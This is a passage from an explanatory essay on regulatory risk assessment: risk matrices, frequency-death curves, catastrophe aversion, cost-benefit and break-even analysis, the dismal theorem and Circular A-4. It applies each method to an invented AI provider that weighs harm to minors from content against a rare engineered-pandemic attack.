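The product is largest in the middle of the line, where both factors are moderate, and shrinks towards either end, where one factor is close to zero. Every risk with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 has a product above 0.125 but rates low, while all the others have a product below 0.125 but rate medium. A manager who always dealt with the medium risk before the low one would choose the smaller risk every time, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

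A company that lists aggregate harms beside rare catastrophes has some risks that are frequent and mild and others that are rare and severe. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox gives this mixture as an example of when the problem may be common in practice. One reason to expect the mixture is that a platform with weekly catastrophes would not still be operating. Vatanpour and colleagues suggest another, which is that risk managers have already made the most serious hazards rarer.

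A downward slope does not guarantee reversed ratings, though. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but no infection rated medium had a smaller calculated risk than one rated low. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data. One likely reason is that their categories rose in tenfold steps, whereas Cox's example divides each axis into equal parts.

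### Four ways to repair the matrix

The most promising fix is to use scales on which each level is ten times the one below. Suppose the example provider has ten likelihood levels, from between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year (level 1) to between 1,000 and 10,000 events a year (level 10). It also has eight severity levels, from a hundredth of a death (level 1) to 100,000 deaths or more (level 8). The provider should add the two levels, because adding exponents multiplies powers of ten. Content harm then scores 10 for likelihood plus 1 for severity, or 11, and the attack scores 3 plus 8, also 11. If the attack becomes ten times as likely, its score rises to 12.

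Adding the logarithmic levels gives the two kinds of harm equal scores when their expected harm is equal. Multiplying the levels would instead give 10 for content harm and 24 for the attack, the opposite order from the five-by-five matrix. Krisper describes a safety standard for road vehicles in which engineers already add the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales.

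The scores are still coarse. Two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold, and one risk is certain to be larger than another only if its total is at least two points higher. The attack's plausible likelihood also spans four levels, so its score could be anywhere from 9 to 12, depending on which level the provider picks. The score is 11 at the midpoint of 1 in 10,000 but 12 at the mean of about 1 in 920. Content harm, with 100 to 10,000 serious injuries a year, scores 10 or 11. An assessor who reported both ranges would have to admit that the matrix cannot rank the two risks, which seems right given how limited the evidence is.

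Some companies might prefer a rule that ranks any risk of top severity first. This would keep an attack from disappearing into the lowest band, but the rule would apply however unlikely the attack was. An attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion, or 0.00001 expected deaths a year, would rank above 1,000 serious injuries. The rule would also put a red cell in the bottom row, and Cox showed that this is inconsistent when the lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero. A company could set a floor of, say, 1 in 1,000,000 and leave anything less likely off the matrix, but then someone would have to show which side of the floor a risk is on, and no record without an attack is long enough to show that.

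The rule can also be manipulated, because a team that wants a bigger budget can usually imagine a chain of events that ends in a thousand deaths. It also includes a judgment about how much worse large losses are than small ones, a question of values that expected harm leaves out. Wall mainly objects that whoever colours the cells decides such questions, often without asking the person responsible for the decision.

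Krisper would replace the matrix with ranges. Repeated random draws from those ranges, as in the attack models of Murray and colleagues, produce a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. If the example provider used only its point estimates, the curve would stay near 100 percent up to 10 death-equivalents, then drop to 1 in 10,000 and remain there up to 100,000 deaths. Both kinds of harm would appear on one curve in the same units, and a reader could see that they have the same average size but different shapes.

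Drawing ranges on the five-by-five matrix would not help, because the attack's entire range fits inside one row. Ranges on the tenfold matrix would show the overlap, but a company that has the ranges can calculate the averages directly and rank the harms without the matrix. The averages are about 109 expected deaths a year for the attack and 21 death-equivalents for content harm. Krisper accepts that assessors can overlook a factor whether they use a matrix or quantitative methods, and that a company using a curve still has to pick a somewhat arbitrary line between tolerable and intolerable losses.

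The remaining fix is to use two matrices, one for harms that happen daily and another for catastrophes, each with its own bands. The provider could then see whether the chance of an attack had moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and whether injuries had fallen from 1,000 to 100. ISO's guidance supports this, warning that one system rarely suits all the circumstances an organisation faces. The drawback is that "high" on one matrix has no fixed relation to "high" on the other. A board that has to divide one safety budget will be tempted to compare the colours anyway, which would mislead it. X similarly warns readers not to take its scores in isolation or use them for other regulatory purposes.

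### Matrices as a way to start a discussion

Defenders of the matrix mostly accept these problems and value it for other reasons. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, finds it useful for presenting data and for getting timely results from a facilitated workshop. In a reply to Cox, he objects that the paper's only table of consequences is a poor example and that its likelihood categories lack proper descriptions. His criticism of vague scales is fair, and a company can fix such scales by defining its levels in numbers. But that doesn't answer the geometric argument, because the example provider's levels have exact limits and the matrix still gives unequal scores to equal risks.

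Vatanpour and colleagues also argue against abandoning the tool, provided that its results inform a decision and never determine it. Building a matrix, they write, can get operational staff to think about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. At the example provider, the people who study harmful videos and the people who test the model for dangerous abilities may seldom meet. Asking both groups to place their risks on one grid would force them to discuss why an injury that is certain to happen should score 10 and an improbable massacre 5, and that discussion would probably be more useful than the scores.

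Platforms do not clearly meet that condition. X sorts its risks into three tiers by their scores after accounting for safeguards, and uses the tiers to decide which areas to work on first. TikTok also uses its tiers to set priorities. A scoring method that cannot distinguish a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an attack from a 1 in 101 chance would then determine how soon anyone tried to reduce that risk.

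## Deciding whether one large loss counts for more than many small ones

The example provider's two invented risks have the same expected harm. One is harmful content that causes ten death-equivalents a year, and the other is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Expected harm is the same whether people die together or one at a time. A regulator has to decide whether to give the attack extra weight, because doing so would leave less money for protecting minors.

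Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare risks with the same average number of deaths and call the one whose possible death tolls are more spread out the more catastrophic. Someone who prefers the less spread-out risk is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the other is catastrophe accepting, and someone who is indifferent, as when ranking risks by expected harm, is neutral.

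Ordinary judgement can favour either spreading a risk or concentrating it. The US president and vice-president do not fly together. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, the average is 2p deaths whether or not they share a plane, but flying separately makes it very unlikely that the country loses both. The economist Thomas Schelling advised the opposite for a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. They should all board the same one, because each person's chance of survival is unchanged and almost certainly no member of the family will be left grieving for the others. In both cases the choice depends on how the deaths would affect other people.

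### Curves of frequency against deaths

Regulators of chemical plants have dealt with this question for decades, usually with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. This is a loss exceedance curve for deaths. For each number N, it gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes rise in tenfold steps.

The regulator then draws a limit line on the same chart:

highest acceptable frequency of N or more deaths = C ÷ N^α

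C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With α = 2, such an accident must be a hundred times as rare, which makes the line catastrophe averse.

The Dutch guideline for group risk has a slope of 2. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), the city's current policy, gives three points on the line for fixed installations: a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. For each kilometre of a transport route, the chances are ten times as high.

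Great Britain's criterion is a single point instead of a line. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that an accident killing 50 people or more at one major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors and since withdrawn, extended the point to other numbers of deaths by assuming a slope of 1.

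| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line (slope 2) | British point, extended with slope 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 million |

At 50 deaths, the British limit allows a frequency 500 times as high as the Dutch line does. Some of that gap exists because the British limit marks what is intolerable, while the Dutch line is a reference for discussion. Extending either to 100,000 deaths is also questionable. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a stadium crush.

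The provider's 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack is a thousand times too high for the neutral British line and a billion times too high for the Dutch one. It would exceed the British line even without any catastrophe aversion, because that line allows a hundredth of an expected death a year at any size of accident and the attack risk amounts to ten. Ten separate deaths a year would exceed that allowance by the same factor. But the Dutch guideline starts at ten deaths in one accident and the British criterion at 50, so neither would cover content harm, which injures people one at a time.

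### How binding the national criteria are

The Dutch figures are still used, but they never had much legal force and now have less. In 1993 a minister defined the line as something for authorities to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable, with the aim of preventing social disruption. Under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, national law no longer prescribes the calculated curve, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explained in advance. Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

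Rotterdam and the province around it have both kept the line. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023) gives the closeness of dense housing and heavy industry there as the reason. A plant above the line may stay above it if it uses the best available techniques, and the province then aims to stop the group risk from growing. In Rotterdam, anyone who wants to build homes near a site above the line must give a fuller justification, including alternative designs with a lower group risk.

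The British criterion also still exists on paper. HSE keeps the 2001 document in the National Archive, and in June 2025 it said on its website that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles. HSE never enforced the criterion as strictly as the word "intolerable" suggests. Its policy in the withdrawn guidance was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, those that were a concern only because many people might die at once. In the same guidance, HSE reported that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents explicit extra weight, and it made expected deaths the preferred measure.

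Limit lines also have a technical weakness. Rotterdam scores a site by the largest ratio between its curve and the line, so only the worst point counts. Suppose the only possible accident at site A would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 0.6 in a billion. At site B, the yearly chances of killing at least 10, at least 100 and 1,000 people are each half of what the line allows. Site A scores 0.6 and site B scores 0.5, so B looks safer, although its expected deaths are about 90 times as high. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that such limits lack a good theoretical grounding, and this seems right.

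### Raising the number of deaths to a power

A weighting formula avoids that problem by adding up all the possible accidents. The simplest version raises the deaths in each accident to a power before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1.2, and content harm treated as ten separate deaths a year, the example works out as follows:

content harm: 10 × 1^1.2 = 10

attack risk: (1 ÷ 10,000) × 100,000^1.2 = 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

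One death raised to any power is still one, so the separate deaths count the same as before, while the attack counts for ten times as much. Other weightings give very different answers. Dutch advisers on flood defences, for example, proposed adding three standard deviations to the average number of deaths a year, according to TU Delft.

| Weighting | Ten separate deaths a year | Attack risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
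| Deaths to the power 0.84 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 19 | 3,010 |
| Deaths to the power 2, as in the Dutch line | 10 | 1,000,000 |

As with the risk matrix, the result depends on what the assessor treats as one event. Each serious injury counts as a hundredth of a death, so the 1,000 injuries are equivalent to 10 deaths before weighting. If the assessor applies the power of 1.2 to each injury separately, the total falls to about 4, because raising a number below one to that power makes it smaller. If the assessor treats the whole year's injuries as one event, the total rises to about 16. The weighting only makes sense if the assessor first converts injuries into deaths and then applies the power only to deaths with a common cause.

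The arithmetic gives no reason to choose 1.2 over other values. A regulator could defend it as a description of public preferences, or as a way to account for harm that a count of deaths leaves out. Research on people's choices is relevant to the first defence.

### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich collected studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 indicate catastrophe acceptance, 3 indicate aversion and 3 are mixed.

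In a 1984 experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, several hundred students chose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10 percent. In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought so, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. When the same people had to allocate a safety budget, 23 percent preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

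Rheinberger's own 2010 study estimated the power directly from choices about road accidents, at 0.84. At that value, a crash that kills ten people counts as about seven single deaths. Participants explained afterwards that they held the authorities responsible for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck.

The studies that found aversion are weaker or more specialised. One involved 22 senior French officials, and some of their choices may have reflected their responsibility for local safety. Another concerned nuclear power, which people dread more than driving. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, while about 40 percent of public administrators took each side.

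This is fairly strong evidence that the public does not want to give extra weight to large road or rail accidents, but much weaker evidence about an engineered pandemic. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The answers also change with the wording. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, 600 people face a disease, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78 percent took the gamble, but only 28 percent did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved.

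Some of the acceptance may also come from psychophysical numbing, the tendency psychologists have found for people to react less to each additional death as the total grows. A regulator has no good reason to copy that. Other participants seem to have had a moral reason for their choice, which the regulator should take more seriously. In either case, the surveys don't support a power above 1, so a regulator who wants one has to show that large disasters do additional harm.

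### Harm beyond the number of deaths

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would address the third problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people.

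One reason to give a single large loss more weight is that a large enough disaster destroys the institutions that would normally limit the damage, while small, separate losses leave them working. Rheinberger and Treich, drawing on the law professor Jonathan Wiener, give the example of a large asteroid collision, after which courts would probably not be operating. Hospitals, insurers and food supplies could also fail, and people who had survived the event itself would then die.

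Another reason to give one large loss more weight is that a society can rebuild after losing a small part of its population, but may not be able to after losing most of it. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, based on a population of 12 billion at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the loss far greater, mainly because of the people who would have lived afterwards.

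These arguments are convincing for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions, but much less so for the provider's attack, because courts and governments kept working through Covid-19, which killed millions. A power of 1.2 treats 100,000 deaths in one attack as equivalent to a million separate deaths, so the provider would have to believe that the attack does further damage worth 900,000 deaths. It might believe this about a pandemic that could grow far beyond 100,000 deaths, but then it should include the larger outcomes in its estimate, each with its own probability.

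Raising the number of deaths to a constant power also fits these arguments poorly. It adds about 60 percent to the weight of a coach crash that kills ten people, which threatens no institution. It gives the death of all 8 billion people alive about 96 times the weight of 8 billion separate deaths, which is far too little for anyone who counts future generations. Estimating the knock-on deaths directly, and listing collapse or extinction as a separate outcome, would add the extra weight where these arguments apply.

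### Fairness to the people at risk

The main objection to giving large losses extra weight is that someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies in a disaster. Suppose a regulator must choose between two technologies for a town of 100,000 people. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, an average of 10 deaths a year. The other exposes each resident to a separate 5 in 10,000 risk of dying each year, an average of 50 deaths. If the regulator raises the number of deaths in each event to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by its probability, the first technology scores 100 and the second 50. The regulator therefore picks the second, and every resident faces five times the risk of dying.

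Rheinberger and Treich show that this problem is general. Welfare formulas that respond to catastrophes can reject an option that is better for each person, and they make the value of saving somebody depend on what happens to people whom the decision does not affect. A defender could fairly reply that the residents might accept some additional risk so that their town, or their children, would survive them. But that is a reason to ask the residents how much risk they would accept, since five times the risk is a large increase.

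The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with sharing risk fairly. If people's risks are independent, the variance of the number of deaths, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is the sum of p(1 − p) over everybody, where p is each person's chance of dying. For a given average, that sum is largest when everyone has the same p, so the fairest distribution of risk is also the most catastrophic by this measure.

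In a 1988 experiment, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Sharing it equally would leave everyone with a 10 percent chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent chance and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way, but the variance is 9 with equal shares and 8.75 with unequal ones. All but one participant chose equal shares, the option with the higher variance. Eliminating the variance entirely would require choosing in advance which ten people die, and almost nobody would call that an improvement.

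Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, but the victims of an engineered pandemic would die of the same cause, so the proof does not directly settle how to treat the provider's attack. It does suggest why so many people in these studies accept the risk of catastrophe. They may be choosing fairness, which brings with it a wider spread of possible death tolls.

Fairness also matters for the example provider because the two harms expose individuals to very different levels of risk. Its most exposed minors face a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a serious injury. That is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the most that HSE thinks any member of the public should have to bear from an imposed risk. If the attack's victims were spread evenly over the EU's roughly 450 million people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 45 million, well below the 1 in a million that HSE regards as broadly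 acceptable.

So a limit on the risk to each person would put the content harm first, while a limit on the number who may die at once would put the attack first. HSE uses both kinds of limit for industrial sites, and a regulator of AI companies could do the same. It would have to decide how much risk any one child should bear and what probability of a mass killing to tolerate, but it would not first have to agree on how many separate deaths equal one disaster.

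## Using cost-benefit analysis when losses are catastrophic or irreversible

Cost-benefit analysis puts a monetary value on the harm a safeguard would prevent, so that a regulator can compare it with the cost of the safeguard. A limit on the risk to each person, or on the size of a disaster, does not take into account the cost of staying below it.

### The standard procedure

The analyst starts with the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists infer this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. US agencies use figures somewhat above $10 million.

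The analyst then multiplies this value by the number of lives saved each year, subtracts the cost, and discounts future years:

net benefit = sum over all years of (lives saved × value of a life − cost) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years from now. At 3 percent, preventing a death a century from now is worth about $520,000 today, and at 7 percent about $11,500. The rate does not favour either of the example provider's invented risks, because both recur every year, but it can reduce the present value of a loss to later generations to almost nothing.

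Cost-benefit analysis works best for widespread harms whose effect per exposure is known, such as air pollution. Epidemiologists have estimated how much each extra microgram of fine particles raises the death rate, and monitors measure how much people breathe in. Each person's risk is small, like the risks economists used to estimate the value of a statistical life. Because so many people are exposed, the number of deaths prevented will be close to the expected number, and researchers can check it afterwards.

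Content harm shares most of these features, but the effect of each exposure is poorly known. At $10 million a life, the provider's 10 death-equivalents a year are worth $100 million. Suppose new recommendation software would halve harmful views for $30 million a year. On this estimate, it would prevent $50 million of harm a year. But the plausible range for content harm is 1 to 100 death-equivalents a year, so the benefit could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million, and the software could cost more than the harm it prevents.

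### A break-even test for the attack

When the benefit is this uncertain, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be to cover the cost. The recommendation software's benefits cover its cost if at least 1 harmful view in about 167,000 leads to a serious injury. The provider only needs to know whether the actual rate is at least that high.

The same test works for the attack. An attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm at $10 million a life. Suppose a set of safeguards, such as stricter account checks and constant monitoring for dangerous requests, costs $500 million a year:

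break-even cut in yearly probability = $500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 5 in 10,000

The provider's central estimate of the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. At that probability, the safeguards would cost five times what they were worth even if they eliminated the risk. The average over all plausible probabilities is about 10.9 in 10,000, which makes the safeguards worth buying if they remove just under half of the risk. Cost-benefit analysis compares expected values, so it should use the average. A company that uses its central estimate instead will reject safeguards that it ought to buy.

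The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that, if AI gave many non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, strong safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty epidemic by 85 in 10,000. If ten companies each spent $500 million on safeguards, they would together need to cut that chance by 50 in 10,000 to justify the cost. The spending would be justified if the survey answers are right, though the scenario was hypothetical and the safeguards also included checks by suppliers of genetic material.

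The company would reach a different answer if it counted only its own losses. If it were worth $50 billion, an attack could cost its owners no more than that, so the safeguards would be worth their cost to the owners only if they cut the yearly chance of an attack by at least 1 in 100. The other $950 billion of harm would fall on people who have no say in the decision, which is a good reason for a regulator to do the calculation.

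### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Break-even analysis needs a figure for the loss. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the average loss from some catastrophes is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Economists ordinarily assume that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. They often write the value of an extra unit of consumption as c^(−η), where c is consumption and η measures how quickly that value rises as consumption falls. With η = 1.4, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its former level values an extra dollar about 25 times as much. The value today of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is the probability-weighted average of these values over all possible futures.

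If future growth followed a bell curve whose spread was known, terrible outcomes would become rare so quickly that this average would be finite. But nobody knows the spread. Analysts have to estimate it from a limited record, and a distribution that allows for errors in the estimate has a heavy tail. As outcomes get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises. An invented example with a milder tail than Weitzman's shows the effect:

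| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 631 | 0.063 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,849 | 0.158 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 398,107 | 0.398 |

Each row adds about two and a half times as much as the one above, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything for a little more security. More data makes the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

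Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a floor below which consumption could not fall and linked it to the value society places on its own survival. The total is then finite, but it depends mostly on where the floor is, and there is very little evidence about that. He also listed other hazards with a similar structure, including biotechnology and runaway computer systems.

William Nordhaus, whose own climate model uses the kind of averaging that Weitzman criticised, replied that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. The value of an extra unit of consumption must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend nearly all its income to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision, and no society behaves like that. Nordhaus also ran his climate model with extreme settings, and it produced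 an economic catastrophe only when several pessimistic assumptions held at once, including that governments did nothing as the damage grew.

Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, and Weitzman about how much depends on the worst outcomes. The example provider faces a version of the same problem when it decides how large an attack could become:

| Deaths in the attack | Cut in yearly probability that justifies $500 million a year |
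| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 160 million |

The last row is less absurd than it looks, since it amounts to 8 billion people each paying about 6 cents to remove a 1 in 160 million chance of dying. But nobody could show that a safeguard fails such a test. Almost anything passes, including two safeguards that work against each other. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay that proposes new US guidance, likewise concludes that heavy tails make the numbers alone unreliable.

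Nordhaus's point that governments can react is much weaker for an engineered pandemic than for climate change. Warming takes decades, which gives governments time to change policy, but a pandemic can spread worldwide in weeks.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that accepts a large value for preventing one catastrophe must also consider the others, and in 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that it can't evaluate them separately. In their model, each catastrophe would permanently cut everyone's consumption, and each policy that prevents one costs a permanent share of consumption.

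Suppose that people would give up 20 percent of their consumption to prevent catastrophe A, or 20 percent to prevent catastrophe B, and that each policy costs 19 percent. Judged separately, both policies pass. Martin and Pindyck's formula gives each set of policies a score, where doing nothing scores 1:

score = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

The formula first converts the percentages into changes in welfare. With η = 2, a share s becomes s ÷ (1 − s), so each benefit is 0.25 and each cost is 0.235. Doing nothing scores 1. Preventing one catastrophe scores 1.25 ÷ 1.235 = 1.01, which is slightly better, but preventing both scores 1.5 ÷ 1.524 = 0.98, which is worse, because benefits add up while costs multiply. Paying for the first policy makes people poorer now, and preventing the first catastrophe makes the future richer, so people become less willing to give up more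 consumption for the future.

Policies to prevent catastrophes need to be judged together when their costs are large shares of the economy. The provider's safeguard would cost $500 million, roughly 0.0025 percent of the EU's yearly output, so a regulator can judge it by itself. A government considering both a long halt to AI development and very strict climate policy would need to judge them together if both were expensive. Someone who argues that each is justified because the catastrophe it prevents is so bad would still have to show that doing both is justified.

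### Decisions that cannot be undone

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions, using the example of a natural area that developers could build on now or later. Lee's *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis* summarises their rule as reducing the expected benefit of an irreversible decision by the value of the options it destroys.

Suppose the example provider is thinking of publishing its model's weights, the files that anyone could use to run the model on their own computers. The company could never recall them. These figures are also invented:

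- publishing now is worth $1 billion to users;
- there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the published model will enable an attack with $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $500 million;
- waiting a year for more tests lowers the benefit to $900 million.

Publishing now has an expected net benefit of $500 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the tests would certainly reveal a dangerous model, which the company would then keep private, waiting is worth almost $900 million, so the option to decide later is worth about $400 million. Even unreliable tests might justify the delay. Waiting is better than publishing now if the tests catch more than about a fifth of the dangers, since at a fifth it would be worth 900 − 0.8 × 500 = $500 million.

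The option value of waiting is lower when the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. For the same reason, option value seldom adds much for content harm. Analysts should count the permanence of a child's injury in the value they assign to the injury, not in the value of waiting.

Sunstein, the legal scholar who judged a small chance of 200 million deaths worse than 200 certain deaths, turned this reasoning into a rule in a 2006 article. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. They might pay for research or monitoring, or bear the cost of a delay.

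Sunstein's other rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. He gives three reasons: people often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can estimate the probabilities. Only the third reason requires a different way of deciding, because the first two are about correcting mistakes, and an agency that calculates expected harm properly has already corrected the first.

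### Deciding without probabilities

Economists call uncertainty that people cannot measure Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) reviews what a regulator can do about it, using AI as one example.

If the analyst knows the range of possible benefits, break-even analysis may still show whether to adopt a rule. Sunstein imagines a rule with a cost of $100 million and benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator should adopt the rule without knowing how likely each figure is. For the example provider, eliminating the attack risk is worth $1 million a year if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000, and $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. A safeguard that eliminated the risk for less than $1 million a year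 would be worth buying, and one that cost more than $10 billion a year would not. The $500 million safeguards fall in between, so the range alone doesn't show whether they are worth buying.

Another approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this rule essentially arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal. The provider's average of 1 in 920 relies on a version of this rule that gives each tenfold band of probability the same weight. Giving equal weight to every probability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100 would raise the average to 1 in 200, and expected deaths from 109 to 500 a year. Weighting the tenfold bands equally is easier to defend, because assessors' estimates of the attack's probability differ by factors of ten. But the choice is still a judgement, and a regulator should see both results.

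A regulator can apply the maximin rule without knowing any probabilities, by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would sensibly take the second.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, suited only unusual cases with three features. People can't estimate the probabilities reliably, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner bases a precautionary principle on these conditions and adds that the threat must be realistic.

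The attack clearly meets Rawls's last condition. It only partly meets the first, because models and surveys give ranges for the probability, however wide. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on the safeguard. Users would lose little if a company removed a small amount of dangerous biology from the training data, so a cautious company could do this without estimating the probability of an attack. Withdrawing a general-purpose model would deprive millions of people of something they value, possibly including medical advances. Sunstein warns against maximin in such cases, where eliminating the worst outcome would impose high costs or rule out large benefits, or where the precaution would create uncertain risks of its own.

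Maximin also has two defects for a company with both kinds of harm. First, safeguards usually make an attack less likely without making it impossible, so the worst outcome is still 100,000 deaths, and maximin places no value on cutting the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Second, the worst case for content harm is 100 death-equivalents a year, so a company that always dealt with the worst outcome first would spend nothing on protecting minors while any chance of an attack remained.

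Sunstein does not claim to have solved the problem, and he describes the end of his essay as "a (mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists. His conditions still help distinguish safeguards that are cheap enough for a company to adopt without estimating the probability of a catastrophe from those it can't justify without an estimate.

### Circular A-4 and its 2023 revision

The most detailed official instructions for this kind of analysis are in Circular A-4, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. Sunstein, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, calls the circular the "Economic Constitution of the United States".

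Agencies following the 2003 version use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and normally assume that society is risk-neutral. That version also recommends break-even analysis for effects that agencies can't quantify. It lets them consider waiting for better data as a separate alternative, provided they take the costs of delay into account.

Researchers had criticised this guidance for saying too little about disasters. Phillips-Robins wrote that no public US cost-benefit assessment had covered preventing bioterrorism or an AI catastrophe. He proposed adding a discussion of catastrophic and existential risks to the Circular, and an executive order that would require agencies to report on those risks.

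OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final text that November. It did not adopt those proposals, but two of its changes affected the analysis of catastrophes. One lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent, which makes preventing a death a century from now worth about $1.4 million today. The other dropped the default assumption of risk neutrality. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), which compared the draft with the 2003 text, agencies could measure what people would pay for protection or calculate a certainty equivalent, which is the sure loss that people would find as bad as the risk. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the final version uses an η of 1.4 for this calculation.

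The size of the adjustment depends on how much each victim loses. For a person with $60,000 a year who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a tenth of it, the average loss is 60 cents and the certainty equivalent is about 65 cents. If the person might lose nine-tenths, the average loss is $5.40 and the certainty equivalent is about $23, more than four times the average. Unlike catastrophe aversion, the adjustment does not depend on how many people lose at the same time. It adds nothing for 100,000 deaths in one attack, but it would add a great deal for an attack that wrecked the economy and left the survivors destitute. The adjustment seems a better way to account for such economic damage than raising the number of deaths to a power.

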